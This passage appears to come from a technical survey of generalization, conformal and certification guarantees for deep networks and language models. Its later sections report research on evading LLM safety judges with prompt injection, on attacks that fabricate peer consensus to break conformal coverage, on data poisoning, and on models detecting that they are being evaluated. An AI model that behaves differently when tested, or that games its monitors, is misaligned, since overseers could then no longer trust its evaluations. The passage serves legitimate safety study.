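4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network makes no errors on the examples outside the set.

The chosen set then serves as the support vectors. Running the procedure on that set alone would pick the same examples in the same order, because the worst example in the full data at each step is also the worst one remaining in the set. This requires the random choices in training to be repeatable. However, the network must train again after every pick and never learns from the examples outside the set, and the bound is weak if the set ends up large.

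### From digits to language models

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) extended description-length bounds to large image datasets. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) lowered the earlier paper's bound on MNIST error from 46% to 11.55% by reducing the size of the compressed network from 6.23 to 0.38 kilobytes. On ImageNet, the bound fell only from 96.5% to 94.1%. This is not vacuous, because guessing among 1,000 classes has an error of 99.9%, but it guarantees an accuracy of only about 6%.

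Language models raise two further difficulties. Neighbouring tokens in a text depend on each other, which violates the assumption of independent examples, so Lotfi and colleagues count each document as one example. The usual loss is also unbounded, because it becomes infinite if a model gives the correct token zero probability. They therefore mix the model's predictions with a small amount of random guessing, which keeps every probability above a fixed minimum.

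They trained a compressed version of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The table gives the results in bits per token, where b bits mean that the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of 1/2^b.

| Model | Proved limit | Measured on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed GPT-2 | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Ordinary GPT-2 | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Random guessing | – | 15.62 |

The compressed model has a non-vacuous bound, with a proved limit of 96.4% on its error in predicting the next token. However, it typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 1,500, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary model, and it often writes ungrammatical text.

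Later bounds require less compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) treats each token as a data point, which greatly increases the effective sample size. The GPT-2 model with the best bound under this approach writes visibly more coherent text than the more heavily compressed models used for earlier bounds.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, avoid storing the weights at all. Their file contains instructions for repeating the training:

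- A student model proposes pieces of training text, using random numbers that anyone can reproduce.
- A teacher model, trained on real text, picks one proposal, and the student trains on it.
- The file records only which proposal the teacher picked.

When the student already agrees with the teacher, almost any proposal is acceptable, so recording the choice takes very few bits. The length of the file therefore depends on how much the student still had to learn at each step. For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common recipe, the length is roughly one bit per parameter, and this ratio falls as models grow. The resulting bounds, which cover the student but not the teacher, are tighter for billion-parameter models than those from an idealized method that stores each weight in four bits without losing any accuracy.

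### A bound for reinforcement learning

The most useful numbers so far come from certifying small updates to a model that already works well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies description-length bounds to a common way of improving a language model's reasoning. The model writes answers to problems, and a program checks them, perhaps by comparing a result with the known solution or running unit tests on code. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely.

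A language model picks each token at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. There are too many possible answers to average over, and their probabilities depend on the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the model. For every token in the vocabulary, the program draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution and adds it to the token's score, then picks the token with the highest total. Each token has the same chance of being picked as in ordinary sampling. The model, the prompt and the random numbers now determine the answer. Because the random numbers, like the prompts, come from a source that doesn't depend on the model, Zhu and colleagues can treat them as part of the data in the bound.

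The theorem gives a lower limit on accuracy. For m training prompts, n answers per prompt and an update that takes C bits to describe, the following holds for all updates at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

accuracy on new prompts ≥ accuracy on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n)·√( (C·ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) ).

The 1/√n accounts for testing only a limited number of answers. With 64 answers per prompt, it increases the penalty by an eighth, and reducing that increase takes only more computing time to test more answers. Reducing the rest of the penalty takes more prompts or a shorter update.

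With 10,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the square root for a 64-bit update is √((44.4 + 8.3 + 3.7)/20,000), or about 0.053. This lowers the guaranteed accuracy by about five percentage points. For a billion parameters of 16 bits each, C is 16 billion and the square root is about 745. Since accuracy can't exceed 1, subtracting 745 from it gives no useful guarantee.

The theorem holds for any method of finding the update, so a large model can do the searching as long as the final update is short. Zhu and colleagues proceed in three stages:

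1. They train a teacher by reinforcement learning. It consists of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, and a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them.
2. They distil the teacher into a student with a much smaller adapter, called TinyLoRA. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher's probabilities provide feedback on every token. The adapter has 16 adjustable numbers for each of 249 parts of the network, or 3,984 in all.
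3. They round each number to one of five values and compress the list.

The finished update is under 1,000 bytes. The table gives its length in each of the four domains and the total penalty that follows from the theorem. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 training problems instead of the full set, which accounts for 2.2 points of each penalty.

| Domain | Training problems | Length of update | Penalty, in percentage points |
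|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 |

The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the students' measured accuracy. It is 9 to 51 points above the original model's measured accuracy, so the improvement isn't just memorization of the training problems. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

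Distillation matters because a single reward per answer gives such a small adapter too little to learn from. Without distillation, the guaranteed accuracy was 15 points lower on average. Even the smallest ordinary LoRA adapter gave a vacuous bound for this model, however coarsely Zhu and colleagues rounded the adapter's weights.

The results also depend on having hundreds of thousands of problems that a program can check. With only 10,000 problems, the penalty for the mathematics update would be more than 50 points.

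### Shorter updates for smaller datasets

When data are scarce, an even shorter update can still give a useful bound. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify models that judge whether another model's response is safe. Their smallest adapter learns one number for each layer and rounds it to two bits. All layers share one 16-bit scale, because storing a separate scale for each layer would take far more space than the numbers. In a 32-layer model, the numbers and the scale take 80 bits in total.

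The table gives ranges across five judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. All the figures are error rates.

| Dataset | Examples for training and bound | Small adapter, proved limit | Small adapter, test error | Ordinary LoRA, test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
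| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the bound is within two points of the test error. Every bound for ordinary LoRA is vacuous, even on BeaverTails, because those adapters take between 0.8 and 28 million bits to describe. The best number of bits to round to depends on the amount of data. Rounding to two bits gave the tightest bounds on the two small datasets. Four bits worked better on the large ones, where the extra bits loosened the bound only slightly and coarser rounding loosened it more.

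### What the bounds cover

The bounds often apply to a different model from the one people would prefer to use. Dziugaite and Roy's bound covers a network that samples new weights for every prediction. The other bounds cover compressed networks, student networks or networks trained by Pick-To-Learn. Extra data can extend a bound from one of these models to an unmodified network if the two usually make the same predictions.

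In the bounds of Zhu and colleagues and Lamb and colleagues, the base model's weights don't count toward the description length, however many there are, because the base model is part of the fixed program that rebuilds the final one. This is valid only if the base model doesn't depend on the examples used to compute the bound. If its pretraining data contained the same problems and answers, the prior depends on those examples and the theorem doesn't apply. Zhu and colleagues used public problem collections released before Qwen3.5, so some overlap is possible.

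The description must also encode everything else learned from the data, including the choice of configuration. Picking the best of 1,000 configurations adds only ten bits.

New data must also come from the same distribution as the training sample. For a safety judge, Lamb and colleagues require the monitored model's weights, system prompt, method of picking tokens and mix of user prompts to stay the same. The sample can include adversarial prompts, but if an attacker invents a new kind of prompt or the monitored model is updated, the distribution changes and a new bound is needed.

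### Do these bounds explain generalization?

A bound certifies a network if it proves that the error is low. To explain why deep learning works, it must also identify the property that makes ordinary training succeed. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* claims in its title that its bounds can provide such an explanation, and there is some evidence for this claim.

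Unlike bounds based on network size, bounds based on description length can distinguish learning from memorization. Random labels for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, since each label is one of ten. A network that reproduces them all takes at least that many bits to describe, so its penalty is above 1 and the bound is rightly vacuous. A network that learns from true labels can have a much shorter description because those labels follow patterns.

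Description length also matches some trends in language models. Qiu and colleagues found that larger models need fewer bits to reach the same loss, which fits the observation that larger models generalize better. When they trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, their bound was best after about one pass and then worsened, as expected if the model was gradually memorizing the text. Lotfi and colleagues found that their bounds became weaker when they shuffled the tokens in the training text.

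But a long description doesn't imply a high error. In the tests by Lamb and colleagues, ordinary LoRA adapters had vacuous bounds but lower test errors than the small adapters on all four datasets. These bounds don't capture what makes the larger adapters accurate on new data. The bound was also no better than held-out data for choosing among small adapters. For one judge, picking the adapter with the best bound led to an average test error of 21.7%, compared with 20.9% for picking the one that did best on held-out data.

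The networks with good bounds were also found by searching for good bounds. Dziugaite and Roy adjusted the noise in each weight to minimize the bound, and showed that low-error regions exist near the networks that SGD finds. They say that a fuller explanation must show that SGD necessarily produces networks near such regions under natural conditions. Bounds for updates to language models leave out the base model, so they can't explain where most of the ability comes from.

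Testing the model on held-out data is a simpler way to certify a limit on its error than using these bounds. Lamb and colleagues found that it gave a tighter limit than their bounds when they set aside about 10% of the examples in the two small datasets, or about 1% in Aegis. Their bounds are most useful when labelled examples are so scarce that all of them are needed for training.

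## Which guarantees hold for any model, deep or not?

Test-set bounds, conformal prediction and risk control carry over to deep networks unchanged, because their proofs use only the model's outputs on data held out from training. Randomized smoothing also treats the network as a black box, but it certifies a noisy version of the network. The first three guarantees hold only if new cases come from the same source as the held-out data and the model runs the same way on both. One of these conditions often fails for language models.

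### The test-set bound

Suppose a fixed model has an unknown error rate p and is tested on n fresh cases drawn independently from the source it will face in use. The chance that it makes no errors is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.03% and n = 10,000, that chance is just under 5%, so a model that makes no errors on 10,000 cases has an error rate below about 0.03% at 95% confidence. At confidence 1 − δ, the upper limit after n cases without an error is 1 − δ^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for δ = 0.05.

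If the model makes k errors, the limit is the largest error rate p at which the probability of k or fewer errors is at least δ. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) states this theorem and credits it to Langford (2005). For 200 errors in 10,000 cases, the limit is about 2.25%. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) notes that no tighter limit is possible without further assumptions about the data source.

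The formula doesn't depend on the model's size, so a network with a billion weights gets the same bound as a linear classifier with the same test result. The VC bound, by contrast, gets looser as a linear classifier gains features.

The same calculation can bound how often a language model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt, since the model picks its words at random. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sample many answers and have a safety classifier label each one. Rare harms are difficult to bound because showing that the probability is below one in a million, at 95% confidence, requires about three million harmless answers. If no sampled answer is harmful, the lower bound on the probability is zero.

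To get a better lower limit, Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the safety classifier's labels are right, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm, so this limit holds with certainty.

### What goes wrong when the test set is reused

The proof requires the model to be fixed before anyone looks at the test data. A program that stores the test answers would score perfectly and could be wrong on all other data.

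Choosing the best of several models causes a milder version of this problem. If 20 models all have unacceptable error rates and each has an independent 5% chance of passing its test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing δ by the number of models. With 1,000 candidates, the upper limit on the error rate of a model with no errors in 10,000 cases rises only from 0.03% to 0.10%.

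That correction assumes the list of candidates was fixed before testing began. More often, developers look at a result, change the model and test again. If they learn only "pass" or "fail" each time, 100 rounds can produce up to 2¹⁰⁰ histories, and the correction has to cover every model that could have arisen. The limit for a model with no test errors is then about 0.72%. If developers also see which cases failed, the number of possible histories grows much faster, and the guarantee soon becomes useless.

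### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as making no assumptions at all about the model. The usual version, which Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, has four steps:

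1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model didn't train on, called the calibration set.
2. Give each example a score that is high when the model does badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

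With 1,000 calibration examples, 0.9 × 1,001 is 900.9, so the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. For a picture that the network rates as 60% cat, 25% dog and 10% fox, the set is {cat, dog}.

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning the 1,000 calibration examples and the new one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. If we sort all 1,001 scores and there are no ties, the new example's score is equally likely to be in any position. The output contains the correct label exactly when that score is among the 901 smallest, which has probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%. The proof doesn't depend on how the model computed its probabilities.

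### Why coverage is only an average

The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that the true coverage for a single calibration set of 1,000 examples is typically between 88% and 92%.

The average over inputs matters more. Suppose 90% of patients belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the sets always contain the right diagnosis for group A and never for group B, coverage is still 90%. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. Calibrating separately on each group guarantees 90% within each, but this requires choosing the groups in advance and collecting enough labelled examples from each.

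The guarantee also holds for a network that has learned nothing. If its scores are random noise, each label has about a 90% chance of falling below the threshold. With 1,000 classes, the output is a useless set of about 900 labels that contains the right one 90% of the time. A better network gives smaller sets at the same coverage.

### Risk control

Some applications need to limit errors other than leaving out the right label. A program that outlines tumours in scans, for example, should limit the share of tumour pixels it misses. Conformal risk control handles any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the output becomes more cautious, which in this example means a larger outline. It picks the least cautious setting whose average loss on the calibration set is at most α − (1 − α)/n, where α is the target and n is the number of calibration examples. With 1,000 examples and a target of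 10%, the average calibration loss must be at most 9.91%. The expected loss on a new case is then at most 10%.

A related method, Learn-then-Test, drops the condition on the loss. It tests each candidate setting separately, much like the test-set bound, and corrects for the number of candidates.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to choose instructions for a language model that blocks attacks on another system. The paper's first method generates 20 candidate prompts using training data. It then uses separate data and the Bonferroni correction to compute an upper limit on each prompt's missed-attack rate, and discards the prompts whose limit exceeds the target. Of the remaining prompts, it picks the one that blocks the fewest harmless requests. In 4 of 12 tests on prompt injection, where an attacker hides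 instructions in the input, no candidate qualified.

The second method keeps rewriting prompts in response to earlier results. To keep the guarantee valid, it reveals as little as possible about the certification data and corrects for the number of histories the search could have had. It found a qualifying prompt in all 12 tests. The table gives its results on BIPIA, a collection of attacks hidden in ordinary text, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The guarantee holds with 90% confidence.

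| Permitted missed-attack rate | Measured missed-attack rate | Harmless requests allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 78% |
| 20% | 14% | 85% |
| 30% | 18% | 89% |

The original handwritten prompt missed 38% of attacks and allowed 93% of harmless requests. Even the strictest certificate allows up to one attack in ten to succeed. It applies only to the mix of attacks in the data, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying variations until one gets through. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a prompt certified to miss at most 10% of attacks still missed at most 7% when the attacker had 100 tries at each attack, but that result was only measured, not guaranteed.

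### Making a language model's answers factual

Conformal methods can also remove false statements from a language model's answer. A program splits the answer into claims, scores how well the evidence supports each one, and deletes those that score below a threshold. It sets the threshold using calibration data so that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, all the remaining claims are true.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on biographies, mathematics problems and search queries and found that high factuality targets often led to empty or uninformative answers. Listing 900 labels for a picture has the same weakness, since it can also meet the guarantee without being informative.

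They then replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, and the share of fully factual answers dropped well below the target. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration data restored the guarantee, but many more answers were empty. In practice nobody knows the right proportion in advance, and assuming one that was too low left factuality far below the target.

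### When use differs from calibration

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 language models on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Every model's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several models fell below it on more than half.

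Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It trains a classifier to tell the two subjects apart and derives the weights from the classifier's output. This raised coverage most where the shortfall was largest, but also made the sets somewhat larger. However, the method needs a batch of questions from the new subject, and its guarantee is weaker. Coverage can fall short of 90% by an amount that depends on how differently the scores behave in the two subjects. Nobody can measure that amount without the correct answers.

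Coverage can fail even when the questions stay the same, because the model may change. Operators often change a model's temperature, which controls how evenly it spreads probability over possible answers, or store its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If three options have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, they become 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A threshold that keeps every option above 0.25 now excludes the second option, although the model still ranks it second.

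In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small language models under 12 combinations of temperature and number format. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, they ran the models at a low temperature with four-bit weights. Coverage was 90.2% when calibration used the same settings. When calibration used one of the other 11 combinations, coverage averaged 63.9%, and the worst combination for each model gave 50.8% on average. The effect was much smaller on some other datasets. Calibrating under every combination and using the highest threshold restored coverage in nearly all cases, but the prediction sets were again larger.

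Attackers can cause this kind of failure on purpose. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated four open models while each answered questions on its own, then showed them a fabricated conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer. Coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Reweighting by question doesn't help, because the questions haven't changed.

An attacker can also greatly reduce coverage on some questions without changing the average much, so someone who monitors only the average could easily miss the attack. Hu and Su averaged the four models' predictions and attacked only the 10% of questions on which the combined system was least confident, which an attacker can identify without knowing the answers. Coverage on those questions fell from 92% to 52%, but overall coverage fell only from 90% to 86%.

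The attack also undermines systems that act on their own when the set contains a single answer and otherwise ask a human. The set contained only the wrong answer for 12% of the questions where peer pressure changed the combined system's top answer from right to wrong. For the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

### When the model can tell it is being tested

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) lists three requirements for predicting a model's behaviour in use from safety tests. The sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent real ones, and good behaviour must extend beyond the test cases. The test-set bound addresses only the sample size requirement.

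*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers a model whose behavior depends on an input feature that is rare in tests but common in use. Suppose the feature appears in one test input in 100,000 and in half of real inputs, and the model fails whenever it is present. A test of 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of not containing the feature. The model can then pass the test without an error, which gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its error rate, although its error rate in use is 50%.

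Signs that an input is a test could be such a feature. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open-weight models could detect evaluations better than chance, though even the best did so only moderately well. Presenting a request as hypothetical reduced outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points, so refusal rates measured with one framing may not hold for another.

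Developers try to make tests more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares handcrafted tests of GPT-5.2 with simulations of ordinary use. In the simulations, three measures of the model's awareness of being evaluated were within a factor of 2.6 of their levels in real traffic, much closer than in the handcrafted tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in real use, but cautions that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

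Some tests may be impossible to disguise. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in practice, so a model could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

### Measurement or explanation?

A bound computed on held-out data is often tighter than one computed on training data, as it was for Dziugaite and Roy's networks, but the model can't train on the held-out examples. In the small-data experiments of *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021), a test-set bound gave the tightest guarantee, but the predictor it certified had roughly twice the actual error of the PAC-Bayes predictor.

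Gastpar and colleagues object that a held-out test is a "post hoc measurement" that reveals little about why an algorithm generalizes. They want a theory that predicts how learning algorithms behave under many conditions and helps people design better ones. A test result can't do that because it certifies only one finished model, and each new model needs its own test.

The objection matters for science and for planning a training run, but less for deciding whether to use a model that already exists.

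## What happens to guarantees that depend on how the model was trained?

Several classical guarantees concern how a model was trained, for example that training found the best solution or that no single record influenced the result much. For linear models and SVMs, these guarantees follow from the convexity of the training problem, which is not convex for deep networks. Networks can still have privacy, deletion and poisoning guarantees if training adds noise or splits up the data, but this usually lowers accuracy. The exact poisoning certificates for networks assume infinite width.

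### What convexity provides

An SVM without an intercept chooses the weight vector w that minimizes

P(w) = average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)) + λ‖w‖²,

where the average is over the training examples, y is the label (+1 or −1) and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Both parts are convex, and the penalty curves upward in every direction, so exactly one w is best.

A solver can also prove how close it has come to that minimum. It gives each training example i a number aᵢ between 0 and 1 and computes

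D(a) = average of aᵢ − (1/(4λ))·‖average of aᵢyᵢxᵢ‖².

For any such number a, max(0, z) is at least az, so D(a) is at most P(w) for every w. P(w) is therefore above its minimum by at most P(w) − D(a), which is called the duality gap.

Suppose the training data are the inputs 1 and −1 with labels +1 and −1, λ is 1/4, and the solver stops at w = 0.9. Then P(w) is 0.3025. Setting both aᵢ to 0.45 gives D(a) = 0.2475, so the minimum of P lies between these two values. It is 0.25, at w = 1. The gap between P(w) and D(a) also limits the error in the weights, because the squared distance from w to the best solution is at most the gap divided by λ. The gap here is 0.055, so w is within 0.47 of the best value.

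Deep networks have no general certificate that training has come close to the global minimum. But training loss can't be negative, so a network with almost no training loss is provably close to it. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on random labels also pass this test, so passing it doesn't show that a network will generalize. With weight decay, the minimum is above zero and usually unknown, so the test can't be used.

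### Stability

Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, call a learning algorithm uniformly stable with constant β if removing any one training example changes the loss on any input by at most β. For an SVM whose inputs have length at most 1 in the kernel's feature space, the argument runs as follows:

1. Removing one of m examples changes only one term of the average loss.
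2. The penalty λ‖w‖² curves upward everywhere, so this small change moves the best w by at most 1/(2λm).
3. The score of an input of length 1 changes by no more than w does, and the loss by no more than the score. So β is at most 1/(2λm).

They then prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ clipped training loss + 1/(λm) + (1 + 2/λ)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2m)).

The clipped loss is the average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)), with each term capped at 1. With λ = 0.1, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, β is at most 0.0005 and the error is at most 26 percentage points above the clipped loss. With a million examples, the error is at most 2.6 points above it.

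Raising λ to 1 would also shrink it, to 3.7 points with 10,000 examples. But the penalty would then keep the length of w at or below 1, so hardly any training example could reach the required score of 1, and the clipped loss would stay high.

The uniform stability bound depends on the algorithm rather than the class of models, so it holds even for a kernel that can fit any labels. However, Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable algorithm must make some training errors. A network that memorizes all its training labels therefore can't be uniformly stable. Suppose someone removes one image from a copy of CIFAR-10 with random labels and retrains. The remaining data contain no information about that image's label, so the new network misclassifies the image about 90% of the time, whereas the original network classified it correctly.

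A stability guarantee for networks must therefore depend on the data or restrict the training. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2015) restricts the training, and shows that SGD is stable if it runs for few enough steps. The proof compares two runs on datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, the two weight vectors can move further apart only when SGD picks the example that differs.

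The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) states that if no gradient is longer than M, then β is at most 2M²/N times the sum of the step sizes, where N is the number of examples. With M = 1, N = 50,000 and a step size of 0.01, one pass through the data gives β = 0.02 and ten passes give 0.2.

Without convexity, a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. If each step increases the distance between them by 10%, that distance can grow more than 13,000-fold in 100 steps. The non-convex theorem of Hardt and colleagues therefore requires step sizes to shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the steps, which is much faster than they usually shrink in practice. The theorem also assumes a smooth loss, which ReLU networks don't have.

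### Privacy

Under differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. An SVM's stability makes this easy to achieve. In the example above, removing one record moves the weights by at most 0.0005, so a little random noise hides the difference.

The standard formula sets the standard deviation of the noise in each weight to that distance times √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which is 0.0048 for ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. The noise in the score of an input of length 1 then has the same standard deviation, however many weights there are. This is small compared with the scores of at least 1 that the SVM is trained to produce.

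The proof assumes that the solver found the exact minimum, and the duality gap shows whether it came close enough. Stopping early can add up to 2√(gap/λ) to the distance between the two solutions. To keep this addition below 0.0005, the duality gap must be at most about six billionths.

For a deep network, there is usually no useful limit on how far one record can move the weights. A crude remedy is to scale the weight vector down to length C whenever it is longer, so that the weights of any two networks are at most 2C apart. With the same ε and δ, the formula then requires adding noise with a standard deviation of about 19C to every weight. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) notes that this method often performs poorly because it needs so much noise.

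DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, adds noise during training instead. At each step, the program shortens each example's gradient to a fixed length if it is longer, sums the gradients in the batch, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. One record can change the sum by at most that fixed length, so the proof doesn't require the loss function to be convex. Privacy loss accumulates over the steps, and the analysis bounds the total.

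The noise reduces accuracy. In a network with a million weights, a maximum gradient length of 1, batches of 1,000 examples and noise of standard deviation 1 in each weight, the noise vector is about 1,000 long. The sum of the gradients is usually shorter, because it can reach that length only if they all point the same way. Using larger batches or training fewer weights reduces the problem.

### Deleting data

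Laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand that a company erase their data, which may have influenced a trained model. Retraining without the data removes that influence completely but takes a lot of computation for large networks. Certified removal, or unlearning, is meant to produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained without the data, with the difference measured by ε and δ as in differential privacy.

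Guo and colleagues gave such a method for linear models in 2020. Deleting training data moves the minimum of the convex objective only slightly. A single Newton step, which jumps to the minimum of a quadratic approximation, lands close to the new minimum, and noise masks the remaining error.

Certified unlearning has been difficult to extend to deep networks. According to Koloskova and colleagues, earlier certified methods for non-convex models all require a smooth loss, and most also require knowing exactly how smooth it is. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) still assumes convexity, and describes checking its assumptions for transformers and other networks as the main remaining challenge.

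Koloskova and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about the loss. It shrinks the original weights to a maximum length C, then continues training on only the retained data, with clipped gradients and noise at every step. Because these steps don't use the deleted records, each one further obscures the influence those records still have on the weights.

Under their formula, with ε = 0.5, δ = 0.00001, 10,000 steps and a suitably small step size, each step adds noise of about 0.4C to every weight, compared with 19C when all the noise is added at once. But over all the steps the noise builds up to about 41C. Further training without noise can repair the damage this does, and it doesn't weaken the guarantee because it never uses the deleted records. The method is worthwhile only if the noisy steps and the further training together take less computing than retraining from scratch. Koloskova and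 colleagues report that it outperformed existing baselines.

### Poisoned training data

A poisoning certificate guarantees that an attacker who tampers with a limited number of training examples can't change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) provides a method that works with any type of model: split the training data into separate parts, train one network on each, and take a majority vote.

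Inserting or deleting one example affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 150 of 250 networks vote for "cat" and 60 for the runner-up, the attacker must switch 45 votes to create a tie, so the prediction is safe against any 44 insertions or deletions. Altering an example can count as two changes, a deletion and an insertion. The guarantee also requires training to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same network.

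The guarantee thus carries over to deep networks, but it covers the vote, not a single network trained on all the data. Each network is also trained on only a small share of the data. On MNIST, where networks can learn well from few examples, Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions, compared with nine on CIFAR-10.

That trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a prediction takes at least n clean examples to learn, no method can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If the conjecture is true, majority voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

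*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) applies the idea to language models, with 20 copies of OLMo-1B voting on each token. When attackers altered 10% of the preference data, the attack succeeded 9% to 47% of the time against a single model and at most 3% of the time against the vote. These rates are experimental results. The formal guarantee does not cover an attack this large, because 20 votes can certify a token against at most ten changes, far fewer than 10% of any realistic dataset.

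A more direct approach follows the training of a single network and bounds every step. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) applies it to poisoning, deletion and privacy. The method computes a range for each weight that covers every value the attacker could have caused, then uses those ranges to bound the next gradient. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extends the verification method CROWN to networks whose weights are ranges.

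The ranges widen as training goes on. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing method and says the ranges become too wide to guarantee anything within a few training iterations, especially with more than two classes. So far, researchers have tested the range-based approach only on small networks.

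### The neural tangent kernel

Training a very wide network can be approximately convex. Each weight changes only slightly, so the network stays close to its linear approximation around the starting weights. That approximation is a linear model whose features are the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their derivative vectors.

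Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that a network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) stays fixed during training as the width goes to infinity. In that limit, a network trained with squared loss makes the same predictions as kernel regression with the NTK. Chen and colleagues proved in 2021 that such a network, when trained with the SVM's loss, is equivalent to an SVM that uses the NTK as its kernel. Training is then a convex problem with a provable optimum.

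*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses this equivalence to certify networks. Poisoning is difficult to certify against because every possible change to the data requires a new training run. An SVM is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a fixed set of equations and inequalities. The verifier can therefore include these conditions as constraints in a mixed-integer program that searches over the poisoned data and the resulting model together. A non-convex network can satisfy such conditions at many points that training would never reach, so they don't identify the trained model.

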